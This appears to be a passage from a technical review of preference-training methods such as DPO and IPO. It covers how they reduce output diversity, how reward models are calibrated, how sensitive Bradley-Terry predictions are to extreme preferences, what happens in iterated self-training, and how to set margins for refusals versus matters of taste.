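During DPO, diversity fell by 4 points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line. The Think line's DPO data pair responses from stronger and weaker models, so nearly all the labels are unanimous by design. Its small drop doesn't show that unanimous labels are harmless, because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of its diversity. The Instruct line had more diversity left to lose, and its DPO data included extra pairs judged by GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary β, the loss function or the number of votes, so their results can't show how much of the 23-point drop came from runaway margins.

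Part of the loss in diversity is desirable, because wrong answers add diversity too, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the decline remained after excluding wrong answers, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the final models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

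The choice of measure also matters for the Think line's stories, whose variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. One would expect this pattern if training gave similar rewards to different wordings of the same idea, and so kept their relative odds, but strongly favored one idea over another.

Entropy can be similarly misleading. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the model trained with label smoothing during supervised fine-tuning had the highest entropy in the study before reinforcement learning, but the lowest peak success rate with ten attempts per problem afterwards. The smoothing had spread probability over the whole vocabulary, including useless words. Conservative DPO's label smoothing softens only the comparison between the winning and losing responses.

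Majority voting and a mild preference for typical text can also reduce diversity, even without separation. With five judges, majority voting on an 80–20 split raises the optimal policy odds at β = 1 from 4 to 16. If the preference for typical text raises a response's reward by 0.1 for each unit of its log probability under the reference model, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy squares the reference probabilities. Two equally good answers with reference odds of 3 to 1 would end up at 9 to 1.

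### Preference calibration in two reward models

Few studies measure preference calibration directly, but Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, report enough data to estimate it roughly. They used two public reward models, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and a much smaller model based on DeBERTa, to score 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's dialogues.

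| | Nemotron | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where one response gets at least 90% | 4,916 | 1,515 |
| Share of these where the label agrees | 69% | 94% |
| Pairs where the winner gets at least 99% | 1,795 | 167 |
| Pairs where the winner gets less than 5% | 1,184 | 22 |

A calibrated model should agree with the labels on at least 90% of the pairs in the first row. Nemotron is far too confident about these judges' choices, while DeBERTa is about right. Some of Nemotron's disagreement with the labels may reflect different tastes, because other people labeled its training data, and some may come from mistakes in the labels. But neither would justify being so confident about what these judges would choose, especially as Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between judges on this dataset. DeBERTa's result shows that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons doesn't have to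 be overconfident.

### Calibration about answers

Most calibration studies measure whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy, usually on multiple-choice questions. The standard measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, chose four public models that were poorly calibrated after preference training and compared ways to recalibrate them. Three were trained with DPO and the fourth, Vicuna, with RLHF, according to the paper.

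| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 3.8% |

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant, which leaves its ranking of the answers unchanged. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answers to 3,000 questions from the same sources as the test. This gives it an advantage on questions from those sources, but on a science test from another source, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. The label smoothing in this experiment was applied to the target answer letters during later fine-tuning, so its weak results are not evidence about conservative DPO.

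Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to concentrate on one response during preference training and then do the same with answer letters. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether more votes per pair or a finite target would prevent it. They also define collapse as a policy that favors the winner more strongly than judges do, which happens with a small β even when every margin is calibrated.

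Slocum and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the policy's sharpness matters. On two multiple-choice tests, their DPO model was less calibrated than the model it started from. Training with α somewhat above β made the model better calibrated than the starting model, with similar accuracy.

Changing β alone has a smaller effect in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). Lowering DPO's β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident errors on 22,267 questions from 1,595 to 1,701, and the calibration error from 37.0% to 38.9%. The model's margin at the first word or word fragment of its answer grew by 8%, while the log-ratio gap at DPO's optimum for a fixed preference probability would have quadrupled. Either these runs stopped far from the optimum, or most of the overconfidence had another source.

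Lowering β can even reduce a policy's actual drift. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* finds that at a fixed learning rate, the policy barely moves at very small β, moves most at an intermediate value, and moves less at larger ones. Runs with almost identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence. Developers who adjust β to control diversity therefore need to measure the policy's drift, because they can't infer it from β or the loss.

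### How strong preferences affect unseen comparisons

Near-certain preferences can also make a model's other predictions unstable. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between $i$ and $j$ equals the difference between $i$ and $k$ plus the difference between $k$ and $j$, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}}\times\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli solve this for $p_{ij}$ and differentiate:

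$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2}.$$

If $p_{ik}$ is 0.99 and $p_{kj}$ is 0.02, the derivative is about 22, so a small change in the first probability changes the prediction for $i$ against $j$ about 22 times as much. In their example, $i$ and $j$ both nearly always beat $k$, and nobody has compared $i$ with $j$. If training ends with $p_{ik}$ at 98.01%, the model gives $i$ a 50% chance of beating $j$. If it ends at 99.99%, the model gives $i$ 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

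Raising the predicted probability from 98.01% to 99.99% increases the margin from 3.9 to 9.2 but lowers that pair's loss by only 0.02. When labels are unanimous, the margin keeps growing through this range, so the prediction for $i$ against $j$ can depend on when training stops. A finite optimum gives the margin a definite endpoint, even if the corresponding probability is close to 100%.

Large derivatives require extreme probabilities. If $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, the derivative would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Large derivatives would be more common for Nemotron, whose probabilities are often close to 0 or 1.

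In one of Xu and Kankanhalli's examples, Nemotron compares replies to a request for advice on poisoning someone. It gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 99.93% chance of beating a long answer with advice on poisons. After they added a sentence to the reply expressing reluctance to answer, the chance was still 98.2%. But against a shorter harmful answer, the same change reduced the reply's chance from 95% to 44%. The added sentence had lowered the reply's score by about 3.3, a drop that was hardly visible in the first comparison.

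One experiment tested whether DPO produces similar effects by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the relevant examples. The share in which the second beat the third varied across models from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. After one epoch of training at β = 0.1, each model was asked for its preferences 200 times. Small changes in the data sometimes switched the models from almost always choosing one animal to almost always choosing the other.

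This result supports Xu and Kankanhalli's theory less than it appears to. They measured how often the model named each animal, which depends on the policy's odds, not on the preference probability. At β = 0.1, raising the share of labels that favor one animal from 45% to 55% should by itself move DPO's optimal policy from 12% to 88%, if the reference policy favors neither animal. They also report that some of the jumps occurred outside the regions their formula identifies, and suggest that the model's existing biases and incomplete optimization are the reasons.

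They infer that developers can either represent strong preferences and accept less stable predictions, or weaken the preferences to make predictions more stable. They suggest keeping strong preferences for models that only suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, and weakening them for general-purpose models. They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive. But the standard model for rankings still predicts each pairwise choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, so those predictions are just as sensitive as before.

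### Repeated training on a model's own samples

Many developers train in rounds, using the latest model to generate new responses and sometimes as the new reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can concentrate the policy even under IPO, whose optimum in each round is finite.

Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, the policy starts at even odds, and β is 1. IPO's optimal log-ratio gap is 0.3, so with a fixed reference the odds stay at 1.35 to 1 however many rounds follow. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, every round adds another 0.3 to the gap, and the odds reach 20 to 1 after ten rounds and about 8,100 to 1 after thirty. DPO multiplies the odds by 4 each round under the same updating, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same odds as a single round at β = 0.1, about a million to one.

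IPO's target gap between two responses also depends on which other responses are in the sample. Suppose a poor response C always loses to A and B. If the data include all three equally often, A beats a random opponent 77% of the time and B does so 57% of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points. As the policy improves, it stops generating C. With only A and B in the sample, the difference rises to 30 points, and IPO's target gap grows by half. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for rankings in which a few good responses compete and a long tail of poor ones loses to all of them.

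Their analysis also shows that cyclic preferences can make training oscillate. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, a policy that mostly produces *a* generates many comparisons against *a*, which favor *c*. Large updates make the policy overshoot toward *c*, and then *b* gains. They find similar behavior under DPO.

Smaller updates, samples from other sources and a reference that changes less can all stabilize the process. Chen and colleagues derive ranges of settings that guarantee convergence. In the example with A and B, IPO's odds settle at 1.8 to 1 instead of growing forever if each new reference has log odds halfway between those of the original reference and the latest policy.

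### When near-certainty is appropriate

For some requests, the policy should be nearly deterministic. If a user asks how to poison someone, almost all judges would prefer a refusal to instructions, and the policy shouldn't give instructions just because a few judges prefer them. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, β = 1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability, the policy would give the instructions one time in ten. If the reference model already refused 99% of the time, the policy would still give them about once in 900 requests.

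But a large margin between one refusal and one harmful answer is not enough to prevent harmful answers. Training may move probability to other harmful answers that appear in no pair. Nemotron's reversal on the poison question also shows that a small change to a refusal can have a large effect. Near-certainty about refusals could also spread to harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, since the same parameters produce the answers to both.

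Diverse outputs are more valuable where people reasonably disagree or several approaches might work. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% another. If only the less popular technique works, a policy that chose it 40% of the time would need 2.5 attempts on average to reach it. DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 would need 59.

The case for sampling opinions in proportion to their support is less clear for contested political questions. Most users read only one answer, so one in ten people who asked about income inequality would see only the least popular opinion. A single answer that explains all four opinions would represent the disagreement better, even if the policy gave it every time. Variety between answers matters more for fiction, brainstorming and other tasks where people compare many outputs.

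If a refusal pair and a matter-of-taste pair each have one label, label smoothing gives them the same margin, so no single ε suits both. At β = 1, with a reference model that assigns both responses equal probability, policy odds of 10,000 to 1 for the refusal require ε = 0.0001, while odds of 4 to 1 on the matter of taste require ε = 0.2.

Collecting more votes solves only part of the problem. The table shows the policy odds for two pairs with 100 votes each, after adding half a vote to each side.

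| β | Refusal, all 100 votes | Matter of taste, 80 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | $10^{23}$ to 1 | 870,000 to 1 |

The votes now distinguish the two pairs, but β = 1 leaves too much probability on the harmful answer, and β = 0.1 almost eliminates the answer the minority prefers. Developers can avoid this by setting β separately for different types of prompt, such as a small β for clear safety cases and a β near 1 with soft labels where judges disagree. This requires classifying the prompts reliably, and borderline cases will still be difficult.

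*The Alignment Paradox* proposes BDM-DPO, which automatically sets a ceiling on each prompt's margin, with a lower ceiling when the reference model's entropy is higher. Its results stayed the same across the three values of β. However, the reference model's entropy doesn't measure disagreement among judges. A reference model that is equally likely to refuse or comply with a dangerous request may have high entropy on that prompt, so the method could impose a low ceiling where a strong preference is most needed.
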